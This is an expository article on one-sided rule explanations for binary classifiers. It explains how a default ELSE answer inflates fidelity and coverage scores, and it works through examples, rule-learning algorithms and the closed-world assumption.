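# One-sided explanation rules in binary classification: how a default answer inflates coverage, and how to test for it

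## Rules, default answers and the meanings of coverage

One-sided explanation rules are IF-THEN rules that give conditions for when a trained two-class model predicts one class, but none for the other. They belong to explainable AI, the area of machine learning research on making opaque models understandable to people. Any input that matches none of the rules gets the second class by default, and the rules' scores depend a good deal on whether that default counts as part of the explanation.

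### A model and its explainer

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, or instance, to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's two-class (binary) classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return either "refuse" or "grant". The bank trains the classifier on past cases. If the classifier is a deep neural network or another complex model, nobody can find out why it refused someone just by reading it.

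An explainer is a method that produces a readable description of how such a model classifies. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, describe how an explainer usually takes a trained model and returns an approximation of its decision logic as importance scores, a heatmap, text or a set of rules. Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) point out in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* that rules have a practical advantage over scores because they can make predictions, which can be compared with the model's on new instances. There is no established, objective test of whether a ranking of features is correct.

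Fidelity is the share of instances on which the explanation's answer matches the model's prediction, while accuracy is the share on which an answer matches the true label. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant who would in fact have repaid. A rule that also gives "refuse" describes the model correctly, so this applicant raises the rule's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020) likewise holds that explanations should reflect the model's wrong decisions as well as its correct ones.

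*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. It treats fidelity as the foundation of evaluation and leaves accuracy out of its framework. It also notes that matching outputs is a limited test of fidelity, because a simple stand-in can reproduce a model's answers while relying on quite different reasoning. Alkhatib and colleagues report fidelity with three performance measures, only one of which is the plain share of matching answers, and the review mentions computing fidelity class by class when one class is much larger than the other.

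### Rules, rule sets and the default

A condition tests a feature, for instance "income below 20,000". Conditions joined by AND form a conjunction. A rule has the form IF conjunction THEN class, and it fires on an instance that meets all its conditions. Since one conjunction rarely captures a whole class, explainers often produce several and join them with OR. The result is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs, such as "refuse if (income is low AND debt is high) OR (the applicant has defaulted before AND offers no collateral)". The formula is true if at least one of its rules fires.

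Decision trees are a common source of such formulas, because each path from root to leaf is a conjunction of the tests along it. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, describe LogicXGNN, an explainer for neural networks that take graphs as input. It trains a tree to imitate the model's predictions and obtains a set of rules for each class, with each set an OR of ANDs. These rules are two-sided because both classes have stated conditions. One-sided rules also have a long history. According to *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022), a rule set for a binary problem can resemble a single DNF formula with rules only for the positive class. The paper identifies this approach with concept learning, the task of describing one category.

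What happens when no rule fires depends on how the rules are organised. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, distinguishes decision lists, in which the rules are ordered and the first one to fire determines the prediction, from decision sets, in which the rules are unordered. A decision list ends in a default rule, a bare ELSE whose condition is always true. His running example classifies animals as dolphins or not, using these rules in order: an animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, an animal with many teeth is one; otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not; otherwise, it is. Gills, teeth and beak each have two possible values and length has three, which makes 24 possible animals. The gills rule decides 12 of them, the teeth rule 6 and the length rule 2. The remaining 4 are classified as dolphins by default. They have no gills, few teeth and a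 length of 3 or 5, but no rule in the list gives that combination as a reason for a prediction.

A decision set has no ELSE clause unless someone adds one. When the rules for a two-class model are one-sided, adding one is so natural that it is easy to overlook, because there is only one other class to assign. The class an instance receives from the ELSE clause is its default answer.

In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) build a separate rule for every instance and combine the rules of several explainers, but some instances end up with no rule. One of their combining methods gives these instances the most frequent rule for the predicted class or, if there is none, the most frequent rule overall. The other combining methods leave these instances out.

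Suppose a bank model refuses 30 of 100 applications and grants the other 70. An explainer returns one rule: IF income is below 20,000 AND existing debt is above 10,000 THEN refuse. It returns no rule for "grant". The rule fires on 24 applications, and the model refuses 20 of those.

| | Model refuses | Model grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| No rule fires | 10 | 66 | 76 |
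| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

### Discriminative and characteristic rules

The refusal rule runs from conditions to class, but rules can also run from class to conditions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces this distinction to work by Michalski in 1983. A discriminative rule, IF conditions THEN class, gives conditions that suffice to tell a class from the others. A characteristic rule, IF class THEN conditions, gives properties that members of the class share. A trunk is enough to tell an elephant from other animals. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) gives the characteristic rule that if something is an elephant, then it is heavy, large and grey and has big ears, tusks and a trunk. Most of these properties are useless for picking out elephants, because many other animals are grey or heavy, but together they describe the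 animal. Some authors prefer characteristic rules for that reason.

Each direction has its own measure of reliability. Alkhatib and colleagues define the confidence of a discriminative rule as

P(class | conditions) = P(conditions, class) / P(conditions),

the probability that an instance belongs to the class given that it meets the conditions. For a characteristic rule the confidence is

P(conditions | class) = P(conditions, class) / P(class),

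the probability that an instance meets the conditions given that it belongs to the class. The numerators are the same and only the denominators differ. In the loan example, with the model's decisions as the classes, the refusal rule has a discriminative confidence of 20/24, or 83%. Turned around, into "IF refused THEN low income and high debt", it has a characteristic confidence of 20/30, or 67%. So most applicants who fit the description fail, but a third of those who fail do not fit the description.

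Papers define "confidence" differently. Mozolewski and colleagues use it in the discriminative sense, while Moradi and Samwald use it for P(conditions | class) divided by P(conditions), a ratio that can exceed 1. For the refusal rule this ratio is about 2.8, so low income combined with high debt is about 2.8 times as common among refused applications as among all applications.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* infers that readers tend to mistake an implication for an equivalence, based on research on how people confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. A reader who makes this mistake with the refusal rule will conclude that the bank refuses applicants with low income and high debt and gives everyone else a loan. The rule supports only the first conclusion, and the second is false because the table includes 10 other applicants whom the bank refused.

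### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is meant to measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation reaches. Earlier surveys left the idea vague, as Dembinsky and colleagues complain; two described it only as "how generally applicable" an explanation is. Dembinsky and colleagues say that coverage reflects "whether there exists an explanans for every data input or output", where an explanans is the information that does the explaining. For inputs, they measure it as the fraction for which a method gives a valid result. They keep "valid result" broad on purpose. For rules, it means that at least one rule or decision path captures the instance, which still allows quite different coverage figures.

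The narrowest reading counts firings. Mozolewski and colleagues define the coverage of a rule R as

COV(R) = |S(R)| / N,

where S(R) is the set of test instances that satisfy the rule and N is the number of test instances. For a set of rules the corresponding quantity is fired coverage, the share of instances on which at least one rule fires. (Adding up the coverages of the individual rules would count some instances twice.) The loan explanation has a fired coverage of 24/100, or 24%. Whether the model agrees with the rule plays no part in this: the 4 applications that the model grants against the rule count as covered like the other 20.

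In a second sense, an instance is covered if it receives any answer at all. Marques-Silva uses this sense when he describes coverage as a problem for decision sets, since without a default rule there may be points on which no rule fires. He treats coverage as a property that a set of rules either has or lacks over all possible inputs, not as a percentage. It can still be calculated as one for the loan explanation. Adding "ELSE grant" gives all 100 applications an answer, so the explanation's default-inclusive coverage is 100%.

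The wording of the VXAI definition does not settle whether that ELSE "captures" an instance. For a decision list, where the default is formally one of the rules, it seems reasonable to say that it does. Decision trees also reach 100% coverage, since every input follows exactly one path to a leaf, but their coverage is more informative because the path to a "grant" leaf lists the tests that the application passed. The 76 applications that reach "grant" through a bare ELSE have in common only that they did not match the refusal rule.

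The third reading applies to one class at a time. *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* defines an explanation's coverage for a class as the number of instances that the model put in that class and that at least one of the explanation's patterns covers. Dividing this count by the size of the class gives class coverage as a share. Dembinsky and colleagues mention a similar option, counting only rules associated with the correct class. The loan explanation has a class coverage of 20/30, or 67%, for "refuse" and 0/70, or 0%, for "grant", because it has no rule for "grant". When a class has a single rule, class coverage equals that rule's confidence read characteristically, P(conditions | class).

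The same explanation can therefore have a coverage of 24%, 100%, 67% or 0%, depending on the definition and the class. The review also includes output coverage, taken from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), which is the fraction of the classes that appear in the explanation. This too depends on the ELSE, since the explanation contains one of the two classes without it and both with it. Of the review's 41 groups of metrics, only input coverage and output coverage address coverage, while 18 groups directly address fidelity. The review treats coverage as something of a bonus once an explanation is faithful, which may partly explain why the term has no settled definition.

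### When each class has a rule

Suppose the explainer adds a second rule: IF the applicant has a permanent job AND has missed no payment in five years THEN grant. Each application now has one of four outcomes: only the refusal rule fires, only the grant rule fires, neither fires, or both fire. Both would fire, for example, for an applicant with a low income and high debt but also a permanent job and no missed payments in five years.

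Marques-Silva uses "overlap" for cases where rules for different classes fire on the same point, and "failure of coverage" for cases where no rule fires. His dolphin rules show how common both can be. He notes that removing the ELSEs turns the list into a decision set, in which the rules have no order. If we also remove the default rule, the 24 possible animals divide as follows.

| Rules that fire | Loan application | Possible animals |
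|---|---|---|
| Only for the first class | refuse | 8 (not a dolphin) |
| Only for the second class | grant | 4 (dolphin) |
| Neither | no answer | 4 |
| Both | conflicting answers | 8 |

Half the animals get no answer or two conflicting ones. In the original list, the order of the rules hid the conflicts and the default filled the gaps. Careful learning could in principle avoid both problems, but Marques-Silva cites a conjecture that finding decision sets without overlap or gaps belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the NP-complete ones.

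Overlap between rules for the same class is less serious. If two refusal rules fire on one application, the answer is still "refuse", and the rules are at worst partly redundant. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore mention splitting overlap measurements by class, to avoid confusing redundancy within a class with disagreement between classes.

With one-sided rules, only two of the four outcomes can occur. The refusal rule either fires or does not, and there is no grant rule to contradict it when it fires or to support granting when it does not. Of the 76 applications where it does not fire, some might have matched a good grant rule and others would have matched no rule of either kind, but all of them receive the default answer, "grant".

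## How a default answer raises the score

In the loan example, the refusal rule matches the model's decision on 20 of the 100 applications, and "ELSE grant" matches it on another 66, so the explanation has a fidelity of 86%. If we instead count an application as wrong whenever no rule fires, the fidelity is 20%.

### The two parts of the score

Let class 1 be the class that has rules and class 0 the default. Three numbers then determine the fidelity of one-sided rules:

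- p is the share of instances that the model assigns to class 1.
- r is the rate at which the rules fire on those instances, which is the class coverage of class 1.
- f is the rate at which the rules fire on the instances that the model assigns to class 0.

On class 1 the explanation matches the model when a rule fires, which happens on a share p·r of all instances. On class 0 it matches when no rule fires, which happens on a share (1 − p)(1 − f). Adding the two gives

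fidelity with a default = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − f).

If silence, meaning that no rule fires, counts as wrong, only the first term remains:

fidelity with silence counted as wrong = p·r.

The difference, (1 − p)(1 − f), comes entirely from the default. In the loan example it is 0.70 × 66/70, or 66 percentage points.

Researchers in rule learning have long counted a negative example as correctly classified when no rule matches it. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, analyse concept-learning algorithms, which classify a new example as negative if no rule fires. They compare this to Prolog's closed-world assumption, which treats anything a program cannot derive as false. They describe accuracy as the proportion of "correctly explained examples", meaning the positives that the rules cover and the negatives that they do not. This is a reasonable way to score a classifier, which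 has to return a class for every example, but it is less obvious that rules containing nothing about negatives have "explained" them.

### An example with 1,000 instances

Suppose a model assigns 400 of 1,000 instances to class 1 and 600 to class 0. One explainer produces a one-sided rule for class 1. Another produces a rule for each class, and the two rules never fire on the same instance.

| Explainer | What fires | Model says class 1 | Model says class 0 |
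|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Class-1 rule | 240 | 30 |
| One-sided | Nothing | 160 | 570 |
| Two-sided | Class-1 rule | 280 | 20 |
| Two-sided | Class-0 rule | 40 | 420 |
| Two-sided | Nothing | 80 | 160 |

The one-sided rule has p = 0.4, r = 0.6 and f = 0.05. With the default, it matches the model on 240 + 570 = 810 of 1,000 instances, so its fidelity is 81%. The default accounts for 57 of those 81 percentage points. If instances where the rule doesn't fire count as wrong, its fidelity is 24%. The rule fires on 270 of the 1,000 instances, so its fired coverage is 27%.

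The two-sided explainer matches the model on 280 + 420 = 700 instances, a fidelity of 70%, if instances where no rule fires count as wrong. The one-sided explainer scores higher, at 81%, only if it has a default answer and the two-sided explainer does not. If both have the default, the two-sided explainer also matches the model on the 160 class-0 instances where neither of its rules fires, which raises its score to 86%. If neither has it, the two-sided explainer scores 70% and the one-sided explainer scores 24%.

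That can happen unintentionally. In *LOGICXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count an instance as wrong if no rule fires or if rules for both classes fire, which is a natural convention for two-sided rules. With one-sided rules, it is just as natural to read "not class 1" as "class 0", but this changes the convention, because an instance where no rule fires is then assigned to class 0 instead of automatically being counted as wrong.

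The mixed comparison favours the one-sided explainer because the two explainers are tested on different tasks for class 0. The one-sided rule only has to avoid firing on class-0 instances, which it does for 95% of them. The two-sided explainer has to find conditions that class-0 instances meet, which it does for 70%. A narrow rule for class 1 will avoid firing on most of class 0 even if it contains no information about what class 0 is like.

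Giving both explainers the default is fairer, but then the class-0 rule no longer affects the score. If we delete that rule from the two-sided explainer, the score stays at 86%, because the ELSE clause gives the same answer on the 420 instances the rule got right and the 40 it got wrong. Under this convention, a non-overlapping rule for the default class can never change the fidelity, so optimising fidelity does not reward finding one.

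### What an empty rule scores

An empty rule never fires, so r = 0 and f = 0. With a default answer, its fidelity is 1 − p, the share of the default class, which is 60% in the example. If cases where the rule doesn't fire are counted as wrong, it scores 0%.

The one-sided rule's 81% is thus 21 points above what an explanation with no content would get. In general, the improvement over the empty rule is

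p·r − (1 − p)·f,

the share of instances on which the rule fires correctly minus the share on which it fires wrongly. In the example this is 24% − 3%. Fürnkranz and Flach prove the corresponding result for rule learning: ranking rules by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative examples covered. A learner that adds one rule at a time starts from the empty rule set, so its accuracy starts at the share of negative examples. Any first rule that is right on more than half of its firings then raises it.

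The 57 points from the default partly reflect information in the one-sided rule, because the model's answer is more likely to be class 0 when the rule does not fire. It is class 0 in 570 of those 730 cases, or 78%, compared with 60% over all instances. But the empty rule gets 60 points from the default while providing no information, so the size of the default's contribution is a poor guide to how informative a rule is.

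Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses such a baseline to score simple stand-in models that approximate a classifier's probabilities near one input. The score is 1 minus the stand-in's disagreement with the classifier divided by a reference predictor's disagreement with it. A score of 0 means the stand-in does no better than the reference, and 1 means it agrees exactly with the classifier. If we apply the same calculation to class labels, with the empty rule as the reference, the one-sided rule scores 1 − 19/40, or about 0.53, so it removes roughly half of the empty rule's errors.

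A published rule set shows similar proportions. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) explain a neural network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. They learn rules for one topic at a time against the other three. Their rule set for electronics has 15 rules and a final "else: others". The paper's counts for the 15 rules add up to 298 posts covered, 264 of them correctly. The else line covers 1,281 posts, 1,134 of them correctly.

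These counts give a fidelity of 88.5% with the default and 16.7% with silence counted as wrong. With the default, even an empty rule would score 74.0%, because the network assigns only 411 of the 1,579 posts to electronics. Sushil and colleagues report fidelity as an F-score, which is 0.75 for electronics, rather than the 88.5%. The F-score combines the share of firings that are right with the share of the class that the rules reach.

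### Why class weights leave half the score

The 60% for the empty rule depends on the size of class 0, so an obvious remedy is to give both classes equal weight. Balanced fidelity does this by computing fidelity within each class and averaging. Within class 1 it is r, and within class 0, with the default, it is 1 − f, so

balanced fidelity = (r + 1 − f)/2.

The weighted score no longer depends on the share p, so a default class that makes up 95% of the instances counts no more than one that makes up 50%. The empty rule averages 50% whatever the class sizes, because it is still wrong on all of class 1 and right on all of class 0. Weighting changes how much the default class counts towards the total, but every non-match in that class is still treated as a success.

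The formula equals 1/2 + (r − f)/2. The difference r − f is Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this relation in *Balanced Accuracy* for classifiers that label the responses of language models. J is 0 for any rule that fires equally often on both classes, so the empty rule, a rule that fires on everything and a rule that fires at random all score 50%. With a default, the useful part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%, and a rule falls below 50% only if it fires more often on the wrong class than on the right one.

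Without the default, the balanced fidelity of one-sided rules is r/2, so even a rule that fires on every class-1 instance and no others gets 50%. With the default, an empty rule gets the same score. The table gives the scores for the 1,000 instances under all four combinations.

| Explanation | Plain, with default | Plain, silence wrong | Balanced, with default | Balanced, silence wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
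| Empty rule | 60% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| One-sided | 81% | 24% | 77.5% | 30% |
| Two-sided | 86% | 70% | 83.3% | 70% |

Balancing does not remove the problem of mixed conventions either, since the one-sided explainer still scores 77.5% and the two-sided one 70%. Geng and colleagues also weight the classes, so it is worth examining the fidelity of exactly 50% that they report on one dataset for GraphTrail, an explainer with one-sided rules.

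### Which explanations gain most

The default's contribution, (1 − p)(1 − f), grows with the size of the default class. Suppose the one-sided explainer had described class 0 instead, using a rule with the same firing rates. The rule fires on 60% of class 0, or 360 instances, and on 5% of class 1, or 20 instances. Class 1 is now the default, and fidelity is (360 + 380)/1,000, or 74%, compared with 81% before. If silence counts as wrong, the rule for the larger class scores higher, at 36% against 24%. Balanced fidelity is 77.5% in both cases. An author who reports plain fidelity with a default can therefore gain 7 points here by writing rules for the smaller class.

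Standard software makes this choice automatically. RIPPER, the algorithm that Sushil and colleagues use, learns rules for the classes in order of increasing size and leaves the largest to the final else. They list this among the limitations of their method, and call it unsuitable when one class is compared against the rest and the class of interest is the larger one. RIPPER's order is practical because a small class is often easier to describe than everything else put together, but it also makes the default's contribution as large as possible.

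The second factor, 1 − f, is largest for rules that never fire on class 0, and the simplest way to achieve that is to fire rarely. Fürnkranz and Flach note that if a learner tries only to cover as few negative examples as possible, the best rule set is the empty one. A default adds that objective to the score. For example, a very specific rule that fires on 20 of the 400 class-1 instances and none of the 600 others has a fidelity of 62% with the default and 2% without it, so nearly all of its score comes from instances it does not cover. A broad rule that fires on 360 class-1 instances and 120 others covers 18 times as much of class 1, but its fidelity with the default is only 84%. Balanced fidelity separates the two rules better, at 52.5% and 85%.

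Collot and colleagues describe a case in which the classifier that flags less has the higher plain accuracy. Two classifiers look for a behaviour that is present in 200 of 1,000 responses. The first flags 50 of the 200 and raises 20 false alarms, while the second flags 40 and raises none. The second has the higher plain accuracy, 84% to 83%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have a plain accuracy of 80%, within 4 points of both. It is debatable whether the first classifier's 10 extra detections are worth its 20 false alarms. The second scores higher on plain accuracy because that measure gives detections and false alarms equal weight. Balanced accuracy gives each detection four times the weight of a false alarm, because responses without the behaviour are four times as common as responses with it.

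### How this differs from class imbalance

This looks like class imbalance, and the algebra is the same. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) calculates accuracy by multiplying the success rate in each class by that class's share of the data and adding the two products. It notes that when classes are split 75:25, a classifier that always predicts the larger class has a misleading accuracy of 75%.

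Making the classes equal in size separates the effect of the default from the effect of imbalance. With 500 instances in each class, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 50%, but the default still raises the one-sided rule's score. At the same firing rates as before, the rule fires on 300 instances of its target class and 25 of the other. Its fidelity is 77.5% with the default and 30% without it, a difference of 47.5 points. A two-sided explainer that is right on 70% of each class, with silence counted as wrong, still scores 7.5 points lower than the rule with the default.

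Class imbalance concerns how much each class counts, and we can correct it by reweighting or resampling. The default effect depends instead on whether a non-match counts as an answer. Ordinary classifiers must all answer on every instance, so they start from the same baseline, but an explainer's baseline depends on whether it has a default. When the classes are split 50/50, an explainer with no rules scores 50% with a default and 0% without one. An explainer without a default can still exploit imbalance by giving a very broad rule for the larger class, but readers can at least see that rule and judge how little it requires.

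*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests an F-score version of fidelity when the predicted classes are imbalanced. This removes credit for the default's correct answers only if class 1 is the positive class. Those answers are then the true negatives, which the F-score ignores, as Collot and colleagues point out, so the empty rule scores 0%. If class 0 is the positive class, the same answers count as true positives, and the empty rule scores 75% on the 1,000 instances.

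### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the size of the effect depends on the content of the ELSE clause. If there are K classes of equal size, and an explainer has rules for all but one of them and assigns the remaining class in the ELSE clause, the default can be right on at most 1/K of the instances. That is 25% for four classes and 10% for ten. Balanced fidelity becomes the average of the success rates in all K classes, and the empty rule also scores 1/K on it. The default's advantage therefore shrinks as the number of classes grows. If the explainer has rules for only one class, the ELSE clause does not determine an answer, because several classes remain.

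The opposite happens when the ELSE clause says only "some other class", as in the rules for electronics. The default is then right on every instance outside the class the rules describe, and with equal classes the empty rule scores 1 − 1/K. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam with K options per question. Someone who predicts that a guessing student will get each question wrong is right with probability 1 − 1/K, without knowing anything about the student or the exam. With four classes, 1 − 1/K is 75%, close to the 74% for the newsgroup posts, and with 1,000 classes it is 99.9%. The empty rule's balanced fidelity for one class against the rest stays at 50% for any K.

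A default answer still raises the score when the score is averaged over all the classes. If an explainer has separate rules for each of K classes and none of them fires on an instance, the default answer "some other class" is correct in K − 1 of the K comparisons, so the instance counts as mostly explained.

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) works in this setting and reports balanced fidelity. It uses a scorecard to explain single decisions of an image classifier, such as "school bus" or "not school bus". Recognisable parts of the image, such as wheels or rows of windows, earn points if they cover enough of it, and the card accepts the image if the total is high enough. In the main version only evidence for the class counts, and every card they fitted rejects an image in which no part earns points. The test data for the main tasks contain 4,000 random images plus all the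 test images that the classifier assigns to the class (64 for beagles and 56 for school buses). On such data, a card that rejected every image would have a plain fidelity of about 98% but a balanced fidelity of only 50%. The paper reports a balanced fidelity of 98.4% over twenty other classes, which is close to that card's plain fidelity.

Even balanced fidelity depends on which class-0 instances are in the test set, because f depends on them. Tredowicz and colleagues say that their random negatives are mostly easy. When the negatives come from the five classes most similar to the target according to the classifier, fidelity drops to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. Similar classes share parts, so the wheels on the school-bus card appear in 78% of the images of other road vehicles, but in fewer than 1% of random images that are not school buses.

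## The case for stating rules for one class only

A two-class model has only two possible outputs, so a rule that exactly identifies one class also identifies the other. A second rule therefore seems to add nothing.

### One exact rule settles both classes

Suppose a formula φ is true of an instance if and only if the model assigns that instance to class 1. When φ is false, the model must assign the instance to class 0, so the rule "IF φ THEN class 1, ELSE class 0" reproduces the model on every possible input. Any exact formula for class 0 is equivalent to NOT φ, so adding one would not change the rule's predictions.

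Marques-Silva's dolphin classifier has an exact one-sided explanation of this kind. An animal is not a dolphin if it has gills, or if it has few teeth and a length of 4. These two rules fire on 14 of the 24 possible animals, and the other 10 are dolphins. We could add exact rules for dolphins: no gills and many teeth, or no gills and a length of 3 or 5. The explanation would be twice as long and would give the same 24 answers. (Negating a short formula can also produce a very long one, so the second set of rules may cost more than the first.)

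An inexact second set of rules can make the explanation worse. Suppose we add only the rule "an animal with many teeth is a dolphin" from the original list. It applies to 12 animals, but 6 of them have gills, so the explanation now gives conflicting answers for a quarter of all possible animals.

Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, describe the drawbacks of two ways to handle conflicts between rules that predict different classes. Unordered rules need an extra mechanism to choose between conflicting predictions, which makes the rules harder to read as plain logic. Ordered rules resolve conflicts by position, but a reader then can't interpret a rule without the ones before it. One-sided rules avoid both problems because they all predict the same class.

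### How rule learners arrive at a default

One-sided rules also come naturally out of the way most rule learners work. The usual method is separate-and-conquer learning, also called covering:

1. Find one rule that covers many examples of a class and few others.
2. Remove the examples that the rule covers.
3. Repeat with the remaining examples until no acceptable rule is left to find.
4. Assign whatever no rule covers to a default class.

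Webb (1996), in *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, writes that covering algorithms look for the smallest set of rules that adequately describes the training data. They usually start either with no rules or with one rule that assigns everything to the most common class. Some versions then learn only from the examples the current rules get wrong. If such a version starts with the majority class as its default, it already classifies every majority example correctly, so the first rule it adds must predict the smaller class.

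The majority class is the obvious default for a classifier because, without other information, it is the guess that is right most often.

CN2, Clark and Niblett's algorithm, builds each rule from an empty conjunction, which covers everything. It adds tests one at a time and keeps a limited number of the best candidates at each step. To compare candidates, it calculates the entropy of the examples that each one covers,

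−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of class i among those examples. With two classes, an even mixture has an entropy of 1 and a single class has an entropy of 0, so lower is better. CN2 also rejects candidates whose mixture of classes could easily be due to chance. It puts the best remaining candidate at the end of the list, removes the examples it covers and starts again. The last rule in the list predicts the most common class in the training data.

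In a two-class problem, however, CN2 can learn rules for both classes, because each rule predicts the most common class among the examples it covers. Clark and Niblett also describe AQR, which learns a rule for every class in turn and still assigns uncovered examples to the most frequent class. In both algorithms, the default class can also have its own rules, and the default applies only to examples that no rule covers.

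RIPPER produces one-sided rules when there are two classes. It learns rules for the classes in order from rarest to most common and leaves the last class as the default, so in a two-class problem it learns a DNF formula only for the smaller class. Cohen developed RIPPER from an earlier algorithm, IREP, in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995). For each new rule, IREP randomly puts two thirds of the remaining examples in a growing set and the rest in a pruning set. It adds conditions until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set, then deletes conditions from the end of the rule as long as this improves a score on the pruning set.

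Cohen's main changes to IREP include a new pruning score. The old one was

(p + N − n) / (P + N),

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the pruning set, and p and n are the numbers that the rule covers. This is the rule's accuracy with a default answer, because N − n counts the negatives on which the rule does not fire. Cohen found some of its preferences unintuitive. It ranks a rule that covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above one that covers 1,000 positives and a single negative, although the second is far more reliable. He also traced IREP's occasional failure to improve with more data to this score. RIPPER uses (p − n)/(p + n) instead, which gives the first rule 0.33 and the second 0.998. So even a learner that ends with a default gives a rule no credit for uncovered negatives when it prunes.

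Some evidence suggests that classifiers lose little by having rules for only one class. Cohen and Singer (1999), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, present SLIPPER, a two-class learner in which every rule predicts the positive class except for a single default rule. They imposed this restriction to make the rules easier to understand, and describe the result as a generalisation of DNF. On 32 benchmark problems, SLIPPER had a lower error rate than the established rule learners RIPPER (on 20 problems) and C4.5rules (on 22). The positive-class rules have positive weights and the default has a negative one. SLIPPER adds up the weights of the rules that fire and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. An instance can therefore be classified as negative even though a rule for the positive class fires, which cannot happen with an ordinary DNF formula.

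Extra rules do not reliably improve predictions either. Webb compared covering with a method that applies every possible rule, using 100 random data splits for each of 16 tasks. One version of the covering algorithm was more accurate than the better of two all-rules versions in 661 of 1,600 runs, and less accurate in 527. This supports one-sided rules only indirectly, because both methods had rules for every class. These benchmarks also measure accuracy, not fidelity.

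### The closed-world assumption

Assigning class 0 when no rule fires applies the closed-world assumption, which treats as false any statement that cannot be derived. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, illustrates it with a database of four teachers and three students that lists 4 of the 12 possible teacher-student pairs. If we ask which teachers do not teach student B, ordinary logic returns nobody, because the database contains no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers not paired with B.

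The assumption is practical because negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, gives the example of an airline schedule, which lists flights and leaves out the pairs of cities that the airline does not connect.

Two results in the 1977 paper support one-sided rules quite directly. If every statement in a database is a fact or a rule with a single positive conclusion, the closed-world assumption cannot produce a contradiction. Rules of the form "IF conditions THEN refuse" meet this requirement. A statement such as "the bank refuses Anna or Ben" does not. We can derive neither refusal from it. Under the closed-world assumption we would therefore take both to be false, which contradicts the statement.

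The other result concerns purely negative statements, such as "IF conditions THEN NOT refuse". Reiter shows that if a database is consistent and each of its statements has at most one positive part, deleting all the purely negative statements does not change any closed-world answer. This is the logical counterpart of the earlier calculation, where removing a non-overlapping class-0 rule left fidelity at 86%.

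Both results take the closed-world assumption for granted, but in Reiter's words, it "presumes total knowledge" of the domain. If we did not know whether an airline flies from Vancouver to Chicago, we could not leave the flight out of the schedule, because readers would conclude that it does not exist. Similarly, one-sided rules must list every way to get into class 1. An airline can guarantee a complete schedule because it knows all its flights, but an explainer has usually found its rules by searching a sample of the model's predictions, with no guarantee that it has found them all.

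Reiter also notes that even in a closed world, where positive facts are enough to answer questions, negative facts are necessary to maintain a database's integrity. Suppose a database records that block A supports block B, and someone enters that B supports A. Only the negative fact that two blocks cannot support each other exposes the mistake. Explanations are similar. If an explainer adds a bad refusal rule to the loan example, no other refusal rule can contradict it, but a good grant rule would fire on some of the same applications and reveal a conflict. The absence of contradictions is therefore a less clear advantage than it first seemed, because one-sided rules cannot contradict each other even when they are wrong.

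### "Safe" as the absence of harm

The closed-world condition holds by definition for some classes. Suppose a moderation policy lists ten harms and defines a text as safe if it contains none of them. A recipe, a love poem and a question about income tax are all safe, but they need not have anything else in common. A rule for "safe" would have to exclude each of the ten harms in turn, which is what the ELSE clause already does. This is probably the best case for one-sided rules, because "safe" has no separate description for a second rule to state.

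But a model trained to apply the policy can differ from it. The model may have learned to recognise only eight of the ten harms, or it may treat signs of a harmless purpose as evidence that a text is safe. Defining a safe text as one with none of the ten harms therefore doesn't establish how the model classifies texts, which is what an explainer has to describe.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, study language models that judge whether texts are harmful. Their method extracts rules for both verdicts, "harmful" and "harmless". In one example, a judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The explanation lists cutting off heads and distressing imagery as reasons for the verdict, and the culinary context and genuine inquiry as reasons against it. According to a separate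 tool that estimates how much each word affects a decision, "cut off" counts towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" count towards "harmless". For this judge, "harmless" seems to involve more than the absence of listed harms.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. The method prompts another language model for concepts that support each verdict, and that model will tend to propose reasons for "harmless" whether or not the judge relies on any. The method does filter out concepts that the influential words do not support. Gajcin and colleagues compare their rules with a word-based decision tree, not with the "harmful" rules plus a default, so their fidelity scores do not show whether the "harmless" rules are needed.

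A rule can also name what must be absent. One of the electronics rules that Sushil and colleagues found for newsgroup posts requires, among other conditions, that the words "key" and "medication" do not appear. They interpret these conditions as ruling out cryptography and medicine. Unlike a bare ELSE, this rule shows the reader which absences matter.
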